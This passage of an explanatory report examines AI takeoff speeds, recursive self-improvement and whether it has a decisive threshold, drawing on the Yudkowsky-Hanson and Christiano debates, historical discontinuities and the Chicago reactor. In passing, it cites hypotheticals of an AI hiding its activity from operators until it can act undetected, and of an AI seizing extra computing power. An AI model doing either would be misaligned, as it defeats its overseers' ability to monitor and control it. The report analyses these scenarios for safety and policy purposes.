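# Gradual AI progress, the threshold of self-improvement, and the danger of not knowing when

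## What a gradual or an abrupt takeoff would be

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How long it would last depends heavily on AI research, because AI systems now do part of that research. If better systems do more of it, and do it better, the steady progress of recent years could reach a point after which it keeps speeding up with no extra help from people. Nobody knows whether such a point exists, or whether the people nearest to it would notice when they passed it. This uncertainty is itself a safety problem, because testing methods, security and laws take years to put in place, and the people responsible for them have to decide when to start without knowing how long they have.

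By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, while people still set most of the research directions. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. People were still better at choosing problems and judging which results to trust. In November METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the gain to AI. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) takes the estimate seriously but notes that Anthropic withheld much of the data and had an interest in looking fast because it was close to a stock market listing. Even if the estimate is right, the doubling could be the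 low end of a curve that keeps steepening, or a single step up to a new, steady rate.

### One turn of the loop

Building a better model starts with a research question, such as whether a different mix of training data would improve a model's mathematics. A researcher designs an experiment, writes the code for it, runs a small training job on some of the company's chips and interprets the results. Useful changes go into the plan for the next large training run, which produces the successor. Staff then use the successor in the next round of experiments. In 2023 a model contributed short pieces of code that somebody copied into a text editor. By 2026, according to Anthropic, agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents. The *generation time* is the time this loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it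 helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) centres its analysis on this quantity.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to two links. The first runs from algorithms to ability, because algorithmic efficiency and computing power together determine how capable the next model is. The paper defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so halving the computing power doubles the efficiency. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. The second link runs from ability back to algorithms, because a more capable model helps its makers find further improvements sooner. The key quantity is how much a gain in this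 generation's ability adds to the next generation's. That amount shrinks if good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or if the rest of the process has to wait for chips or for work that AI cannot do.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham and colleagues dispute that this is unquestionable, because even fully automated research slows down if each improvement is enough harder to find than the last. Good also began with a machine already superior to everyone at everything, whereas the loop now in use began with systems far below that level. His definition doesn't include a duration, so an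 explosion in his sense could take a weekend or a generation.

### Speed, continuity and self-sustaining progress

"Fast", "sudden" and "self-sustaining" describe different properties of a takeoff, though writers often treat them as one. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, puts a slow takeoff at months or years and a fast one at days or even hours. Progress is continuous if it passes through every intermediate level of ability, and discontinuous if it skips some. The chapter treats speed and continuity as independent, so a slow takeoff can contain sudden jumps and a fast one can be smooth. Cunningham and colleagues define progress as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep it accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. A company could make very fast progress that isn't self-sustaining by buying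 more chips every year, but it would lose that speed when the money ran out.

Smooth progress can still be fast. Suppose the best model's ability, on some agreed scale, doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, then in one and a half, after which the doubling time gets no shorter.

| Months from the start | Level of ability | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
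| 12 | 2 | 12 months |
| 18 | 4 | 6 months |
| 21 | 8 | 3 months |
| 22.5 | 16 | 1.5 months |
| 24 | 32 | 1.5 months |

Ability passes through every value between 1 and 32, so the progress is continuous. An analyst at month 18 who assumed the latest doubling time would hold would expect a level of 8 at month 24, a quarter of the actual level. Over the following year ability would double eight more times, a 256-fold gain, even though the doubling time was no longer shrinking.

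If the doubling times had kept halving forever, ability would have passed every level before month 24. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or vertical asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to doubt that the loop could come close to one for long. The generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, and at some point nobody will be able to make experiments and training runs any shorter. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that goes to infinity in finite time. That definition works in a model, but it excludes a ten-thousandfold gain that then levels off, which anyone living through it would surely call an explosion. It is more practical to use the term broadly, for self-improvement strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating for as long as the conditions last.

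Smooth progress inside a company can still look abrupt from outside. The public sees progress through releases, so if the self-improvement loop speeds up while the interval between releases stays the same, each release brings a larger jump. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts this among the dangers, because much stronger systems would arrive before society had the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

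In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a well-known test of takeoff speed based on economic output rather than on the models themselves. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) quotes it in a survey of sixty years of related terms. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles; otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson put the actual doubling time at about fifteen years. So even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval, though several years of plainly abnormal growth would give warning. The test's weakness is that output can lag behind ability. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case in which AI improves quickly at AI research but much less at most other economic work. Growth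 statistics would then look ordinary well into a takeoff, and a government that relied on them for warning would get it late.

### Where the threshold might lie

By "the threshold", people may mean the moment when AI first speeds up research, when research becomes self-sustaining, or when it no longer needs people. These moments could be years apart.

AI has already sped up AI research, and it did so gradually. The early examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* include work from 2016 in which AI found better methods for training neural networks and a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Such help doesn't necessarily compound. For example, a tool that saves every researcher one day a week raises the pace of research once but doesn't keep raising it.

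Research becomes self-sustaining when AI's own contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, so that a one per cent gain in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by more than one per cent. Crossing this threshold need not cause a sudden jump. With staff and chips held constant, a growth rate that would have drifted down begins to drift up. But leading companies do not hold their staff and chips constant, so an outsider who sees progress accelerate cannot tell from the curve alone whether the cause is the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, or a bigger budget. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calibration in September 2026 and found the loop still too weak to sustain itself, though apparently getting stronger. They add that a loop that has crossed the threshold can fall back below it if some input runs short, in which case the result is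 a temporary growth spurt.

Ajeya Cotra offered a finer scale for the point at which people drop out in an April 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen to a field if every human in it vanished. Until now, output would always have fallen to nothing, as it would on a farm with nobody to drive the tractors. Her first milestone, *adequacy*, is the point at which the machines could make some progress alone. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow the field more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, the field would speed up without people, as in chess, where a human partner now holds back the best programs. Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, but she would not have been astonished if it had. No company would hand its research over to systems that could barely do it, so nobody runs the one experiment that would show when AI research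 reaches adequacy.

The thresholds don't have to come in a fixed order. AI progress could become self-sustaining while people are still doing research, since the definition holds the number of human researchers constant rather than setting it to zero. Favaro and Clark describe roughly this future, in which people keep choosing directions and judging results while the gains from AI compound, and they think it is the most likely of the three they consider. People could also drop out of the research loop without it ever becoming self-sustaining, if ideas get harder to find faster than the machines improve. The number of researchers employed is a poor guide in either case. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might keep employing researchers after AI could match them at equal cost, because of regulation or slowness to change.

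The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. At that point, people are increasingly out of the loop, and progress is accelerating in a way that should continue through what would once have been many years of advances. This is a sensible way to talk, but evidence of a lasting acceleration builds up only after the acceleration has started, so people will tend to recognize the point only after it has passed.

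### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, but the term has no agreed meaning, so people who accept the same facts can disagree about whether RSI has begun. In a note for METR, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* listed the ways people use the term. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from models to better models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The economists decided not to use RSI as a technical term.

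Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun depends a good deal on what the term means. Simon Willison, a programmer, defines it on his weblog as AI systems helping to train their successors. RSI in that sense is well under way, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an article about its own research without spelling out the initials. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, uses the term more ambitiously, to mean automating so much research and engineering that a company's effective workforce grows from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Favaro and Clark, applying the standard of full autonomy, wrote in mid-2026, "We are not there yet".

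Simon Lermen objects to all of these. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, he recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, was writing in 2008 about a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, which is different from an AI that does the job of an AI researcher. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* makes a similar distinction between "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, and "hard" RSI, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The distinction affects how abrupt a takeoff could be, because a program that edits itself might finish a round in minutes, while a company that has to train each successor needs far longer. Some of the expectation of an overnight takeoff probably comes from the older picture. The distinction also matters for safety, because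 a newly trained successor need not share its predecessor's goals.

Others question the word "self". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the self is, given that a model depends on outside signals to tell improvement from noise. At present, the thing that improves is a whole enterprise of models, staff, data and chips. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* for "co-improvement", in which companies build AI to do research together with people, as a safer and more attainable goal than AI that improves itself.

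A strict definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) singles out the most dramatic case, but it would allow progress to accelerate a great deal, with people still nominally in charge, before anyone had to say that RSI had begun. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* avoids this problem with a more inclusive definition, which this report uses from here on. RSI is AI contributing to the making of more capable AI, which then contributes more, whether people do nearly all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains grow explosively or taper off. By this definition, RSI is already happening, and the open question is how strong it will get.

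## Arguments over whether self-improvement has a decisive first step

If AI research becomes self-sustaining, a particular event might mark the change, such as the arrival of the first system able to do a researcher's whole job. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a break of this kind long before any AI could do useful research. Robin Hanson and, later, Paul Christiano expected AI to help with research a little at first and then steadily more. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question in blog posts, mostly from late 2008, which Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 2021, Yudkowsky debated many of the same points with Christiano in a long online chat. Neither exchange ended in agreement, but together they contain most of the arguments people still use.

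### The case for an abrupt start

Yudkowsky began with a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand itself, modify itself and go on improving itself. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) traces this definition to 2007. If programmers give such a system the ordinary task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can install the new method in its own memory and approach its next task with a better mind. People have never been able to redesign their own brains this way. Natural selection produced the human brain, which stayed much the same while people invented writing, science and computers. Yudkowsky therefore rejected the reply that humanity has been improving itself recursively since it took up farming.

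The next premise is that such a loop changes how progress unfolds. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the money as it arrives. If he keeps renewing the bond for fifty years, he collects $25,000. Had he reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would have earned about $105,000 in interest, more than half of it in the last fifteen years. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that past trends come from a world without this particular loop, so nobody should extend them into a world that has it. He did not think that a self-improving AI would follow the formula for compound interest.

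Yudkowsky argued that the loop of self-improvement must either die out or explode. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code and gain perhaps 50 per cent in speed, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved for a few rounds and then stalled. An AI above the critical level would instead "go FOOM", his phrase for a rise far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

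Hanson and Yudkowsky report that Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity in AI progress when AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He allowed for other triggers. For example, an AI that was improving too slowly for anyone to care might rent or seize thousands of times more computing power, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction even though the physics of each atom stays the same.

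Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the "keyhole", the range of conditions under which self-improvement would neither fizzle out nor explode, and this range is wider than he suggested. In the simplest growth equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the speed of improvement depends on the current level of ability raised to some power. If the power is one half, ability grows with the square of time, so it keeps rising without exploding. Every power between zero and one gives a similar result. Yudkowsky also said that no mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff, because real life would contain too many bottlenecks and windfalls. That view is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that only two outcomes are likely. His argument also relies on a seed AI that improves itself, whereas companies today train separate successors, which makes the loop much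 slower.

### The case for a ramp

Christiano's 2018 essay, which proposed the test based on world output, starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of any transformative AI will come first. If the full version could take over the world, the slightly worse one could at least make a fortune, so somebody would have had good reason to pay for it six months earlier. In a later exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano applies this to self-improvement and argues that the slowest possible explosion always happens first. If some system could explode in a day, he reasons, then years earlier there was a system that could have exploded in a month, and it would have done so.

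Christiano expected AI progress to speed up steeply but without a sudden jump. As an illustration, he suggested that AI would at some point make the whole field of AI research twice as productive, that another doubling might follow in six months, and that the next might take three. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. If correct, that would put one company near the start of such a sequence, though Christiano was talking about the whole field. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

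Christiano also described how people could cause an abrupt start themselves. He thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if companies were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then suddenly began using it. Anyone who proposes a temporary ban on automated AI research has to address this risk, because lifting the ban all at once would suddenly apply years of accumulated AI capability to that research.

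Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will exist but denies that they will matter much. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile reached criticality, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. In his other example, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small gain in ability completely changes its behaviour. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives a simpler example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, although the rate of progress has not changed.

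Yudkowsky and Christiano also cited precedents, from Bitcoin and the Wright brothers to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but there are enough of them to support either view. Christiano's argument about incentives is stronger. Large jumps tend to happen where few people have been trying, because the easy gains are still available. Once an industry has put trillions of dollars into a technology, companies should already be selling products at most stages between "useless" and "transformative". This argument is persuasive for abilities that companies can sell, but less so for the hidden abilities in Yudkowsky's example, which no company is trying to develop in small, marketable steps.

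### How sharp is a critical point?

In his essay, Christiano predicts that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with the neutron multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction produces. He says the reaction behaves very differently at a *k* of 0.999 than at 1.001. For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements of equal size that each improvement makes possible. The table shows what follows from a single improvement when *k* is below 1 and when it is above 1.

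| Rounds of improvement | Size of the latest round, *k* = 0.999 | Size of the latest round, *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

Yudkowsky is right about the bottom row. Below the critical point, the process produces about a thousand improvements and stops, while above it the process never stops. In the second row, however, an observer with imperfect measurements could hardly tell the two cases apart. How soon the difference shows depends on how long each round lasts. Ten thousand rounds take ten seconds if each lasts a thousandth of a second, but more than eight centuries if each lasts a month. The process can therefore cross a sharp critical point that decides the eventual outcome without any visible event that day.

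*k* need not stay so close to 1. A better AI might raise it for the next round, and a tenfold increase in computing power might raise it overnight. In Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario, a company excited by an early success makes such an increase. An abrupt start would therefore need either very short rounds or a jump in *k* to well above 1, and the existence of a critical point guarantees neither.

The Astral Codex Ten essay calls the neutron metaphor confusing and replaces it with a thought experiment about Elon Musk. In it, Musk replaces his brain with a computer he can edit, shuts himself away and, after a year, finds a change that raises his IQ by one point. The second change could take longer to find, because he has already made the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Whether an explosion follows depends on which effect is stronger. The balance between them could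 shift gradually, and Musk would notice nothing special in the year it tipped.

### Many parts and many firms

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that a single small project could race ahead of everyone else. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process in private until it can take over most of the world's industries. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, he wrote, and now and then a group of them improves very quickly. But such bursts usually run out, and only three in human history were big enough to permanently change the growth rate of the world economy.

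Hanson thought the closest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at, among other things, improving computers. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience of a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which only a large community of builders and users can supply. He made a similar argument about minds, comparing them to cities. He said both work well because a great many details are right, and no theory lets a planner redesign all of them at once.

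Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't improve the programmer's brain, whereas an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. Hanson thought this argument relied too heavily on a new concept that nobody had tested on familiar cases. They also disagreed about Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common-sense facts, which Hanson admired and Yudkowsky dismissed as hopeless. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score their predictions, lists Cyc among the questions that are now easy to judge, and few people would now judge it in Hanson's favour.

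Developments since Hanson made his case have supported one half of it better than the other. Modern AI development does depend on thousands of people getting details right, and Lambert reports that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last few per cent of performance. But the work has not stayed spread over many firms. Lambert sees two or perhaps three laboratories moving ahead of the rest, with the best models and the money to build the next ones. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software. His argument gives much less reassurance about an acceleration inside a company with thousands of staff and a large share of the world's AI chips, or across the industry as a whole.

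In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The claim requires improvement to keep accelerating for a long time, and he argues that its best-known philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, never gave good enough reasons to expect that. He offers several reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds the arguments for a large jump unconvincing, though it calls the matter an open question.

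Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in 2008. He conceded that diminishing returns must set in somewhere, but said that people who rely on them seldom explain why they should set in around the human level instead of far above it. Thorstad could fairly reply that not knowing where they set in is not evidence of an explosion. His case is strong against anyone who treats an explosion as the default, but much weaker against a more modest prediction. A tenfold acceleration that lasted two years and then faded would fall well short of the explosion he argues against, but would still leave governments and safety researchers badly behind.

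### Whether smooth progress counts against a break

AI has improved fairly steadily for years, which gradualists cite as evidence for their view. Defenders of the abrupt view reply that the dispute was never about whether progress would be smooth before full automation. Their past writing largely supports this. In 2008 Yudkowsky placed the real break at the point when AI could do AI theory, and he listed as one possibility that, before then, researchers would improve a system fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. In 2021 he expected world output to stay on its usual trend until the world ended.

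However, if a view predicts an ordinary-looking curve right up to the break, nothing that happens before the break can do much to support it. That includes the sudden successes, such as the Go program AlphaGo, that Yudkowsky cited against his opponents. Christiano made this complaint at the time. The two spent hours looking for a prediction on which they differed and eventually settled on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but that is very little evidence about what happens when AI takes over AI research.

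Those who argue for a decisive first step must also assume that an AI system can do either all of AI research or none of it. The Astral Codex Ten essay questions this, noting that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems. If some people can do two thirds of the research but not all of it, there can be AI systems like that too. Lambert's analysis supports this doubt. He writes that a runaway loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; it must amplify itself, so that each gain is larger than the last; and it must not lose efficiency as it runs. A laboratory could largely meet any one of these conditions while barely meeting the others.

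### The search for one critical act

Even so, a single act might be the decisive first step. To count as one, it would have to happen at a fairly definite time and be enough to change the course of progress.

AI writing most of the code is the easiest candidate to check, because it has already happened at Anthropic. No particular day stands out as a turning point. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its share of the research. An engineer who keeps rejecting programs and asking for new ones still decides what the program should do, even if AI writes every line. Passing 50 per cent has no special importance either, since going from 49 to 51 per cent matters no more than going from 59 to 61.

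AI also does some of the choosing of experiments, which sounds closer to the heart of research. Lambert describes autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy that lets AI agents run repeated experiments to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors. The agents decide what to try next, but a person has decided what counts as success. Lambert doubts that skill at improving one number will carry over to balancing many goals at once, which he thinks the best researchers do. There are many kinds of choice between picking a setting for the next run and picking a company's research programme for the next year, and nothing in the work itself shows which of them is the first "real" one.

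Training a successor involves writing the training code, preparing the data, designing the tests, fixing what breaks and approving the spending. AI can take over any of these jobs before the rest, so training a successor is less of a single event than the start date of a training run suggests. Even if AI took over all of them, the successor might be no better than the original, or each successor might improve by less than the last, as with the compiler that improves itself once and then stops. Complete autonomy is neither enough for self-sustaining progress nor necessary for it.

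The most promising candidate for a decisive first step is Ajeya Cotra's parity, the point at which losing its AI systems would set a field back more than losing its people. Parity covers all of a field's work, so one impressive ability is not enough to reach it. Whether a field has reached parity still depends on how long the imagined loss lasts. Losing every AI system for an afternoon would be a nuisance, while losing them for a year might force a company to relearn how to write software by hand. A company could also reach parity without any improvement in its AI, by dismissing half its researchers or letting their skills decay. Because parity compares the contributions of AI and people at one moment, it does not show whether AI is improving the next generation of systems fast enough to keep progress accelerating.

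The benefit of automating any one of these acts also depends on which others AI can already do. Suppose that a project takes a researcher four weeks, not counting computing time: a week each to choose the question, design the experiment, write the code and interpret the results. If AI makes the coding instant, the project takes three weeks, so research goes a third faster. If AI has already taken over two of the other jobs, the same advance in coding cuts the project from two weeks to one and doubles the pace. If coding is the only job left for people, automating it removes the human delay altogether. The same would be true of whichever job AI took over last, so that job would look like the decisive one.

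This calculation also shows where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about the final step. If people must do the last job and AI cannot do it even badly, handing it over to AI produces a sudden jump. Christiano expects people to be adding only a modest improvement by the time AI takes over, because a company in a hurry would rather accept a slightly worse decision from a machine than wait a week for a person. That seems right for most research decisions. It may be wrong where the law or a company's own safety rules require human approval, and the timing of the jump would then depend on policy.

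### A threshold without a first moment

Self-improvement can have a threshold even if no single act makes the difference. *AGI is not a milestone* comes close to denying this when it argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be unobservable because no clear threshold of capability has any particular significance. The essay makes a good case against waiting for an announcement, but a difference can be important without having a clear boundary. Assuming otherwise is an old mistake, which philosophers know as the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet anyone who repeats this often enough ends up with a single grain.

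No minute of the morning is the first minute of day, and a person who compares each minute only with the one before will never notice night ending, but midnight is still dark and noon is still light. Similarly, AI research in 2015, when people did essentially all of it, would differ completely from research that speeds up year after year without human help, even if historians could never agree on the month when one became the other.

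The self-sustaining threshold may well resemble sunrise, which astronomers define exactly as the moment when the upper edge of the sun appears on the horizon. The sky does not suddenly brighten at that moment, since it has been getting lighter for half an hour, and on a cloudy morning nobody sees the sun come up. The threshold is also defined exactly, but crossing it need not coincide with any act that a journalist could report or a regulator could name.

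None of this proves that the threshold exists. AI could help more with research each year without ever reaching such a threshold, if the research gets harder faster than AI's help grows. A list of the jobs that AI has taken over cannot settle the question, because it leaves out how much each improvement adds to the next.

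## What history shows about jumps and thresholds

Nobody has yet seen AI research become self-sustaining, so people on both sides argue from hand-picked precedents in other fields. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), AI Impacts instead went through the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies to count how often progress had jumped far ahead of its earlier trend.

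### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts began its study of abrupt progress with about ninety suggested cases. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from Facebook, Quora and a cash bounty, and some from searching Google Images for steep graphs. The study covers 38 trends. At each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to get that far. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

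The researchers found 88 jumps of ten or more years' progress, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large jumps were also robust, and ten events produced all 14. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosive power per unit of weight, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. That was some 7,000 years of progress at once. But the paper found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so even this jump depends on which measure one uses.

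The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed at which a military load could cross the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes had that range, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The speeds of earlier Atlantic crossings gave no warning of the jump, but somebody who also plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957.

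The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so they describe their count as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Patchy records can also create false jumps. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because the researchers know so little about earlier machines. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. Warships, however, had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and by that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes then stopped following that curve, and about forty years passed before anyone built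 a larger ship.

Only two of the trends concern AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the accuracy of image recognition up to AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in 2012. Neither contains a ten-year jump, but this is limited reassurance because ten years is a long time in a fast-moving field. If algorithms improve two and a half times a year, as they have on the GPT-2 measure, a ten-year jump would be a gain of roughly ten thousandfold. A sixteenfold gain overnight would be abrupt to any safety team, but it would be only a three-year jump and would not appear in the count.

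Sudden changes in the rate of progress are probably more relevant to self-improvement than single leaps. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, physicists found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, up from a record of around 30 the year before. The rate of increase went from 0.4 kelvin a year to 5.7. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would give a company reason to expect more fast progress rather than treat the advance as a one-off.

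### The Chicago reactor

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor recorded its approach to the critical point in detail, so we can check Yudkowsky's comparison against their measurements. In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked graphite and uranium, layer by layer, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface for a chain reaction to continue. Each new layer reduced the share that escaped, which raised the multiplication factor *k* a little closer to 1. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the results, some of which appear below.

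| Layers | Activity of the foil (counts per minute) | Square of the pile's effective radius, divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no upper limit | – |

The team used the right-hand column to forecast when *k* would reach exactly 1, at which point the number would be zero. It fell steadily as the pile grew. If the materials had been only just good enough for an infinitely large pile to reach a *k* of 1, it would have stayed constant. The curve met zero at about layer 56. Even a straight line through the readings at layers 36 and 45 gives layer 53, so the team could see roughly where the threshold lay with eleven layers still to go.

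They stopped at layer 57. On 2 December they slowly withdrew the last strip of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Once it was fully out, *k* was about 1.0006 and the reaction's intensity doubled about once a minute. The automatic safety rods ended the first run at about half a watt. Popular accounts often give a doubling time of two minutes, probably because Fermi also quotes a "relaxation time" of two minutes, a slightly different quantity.

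Layer 56 was much like layer 55, but once it was in place, the neutron intensity in the pile kept growing until something stopped it, instead of settling at a fixed level. Yudkowsky is therefore right that small, regular steps can produce a change in kind. But the foil's activity had already risen nearly 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, so anyone with the right instrument had ample warning.

The reaction was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. With a control strip one centimetre past the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. But the margin for error was small. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on *If Anyone Builds It*, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, once *k* is about 0.65 per cent above the critical point, the reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons and explodes. In AI research,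 the time needed to train and test each new system creates a similar delay. Pesce (2026) argues in *Delayed Neutrons* that such delays are what keep AI self-improvement governable, and that they are shrinking.

The comparison fails on safety because the Chicago team could measure how close the pile was to the threshold and predict when it would cross. Nobody has an equivalent of the indium foil for AI research. The physicists could also change one thing at a time, adding a layer and then waiting for the morning's reading, whereas an AI company changes its models, chips and staff together. A self-improving AI might also, in effect, add to itself, which the pile could not do.

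*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits the team's safety to Fermi's deep understanding of the physics, and warns that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. The warning is fair, but theory alone would not have been enough in Chicago. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, records that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. If the team had trusted those estimates and skipped the nightly measurements, it would have built past the threshold.

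### From apes to people

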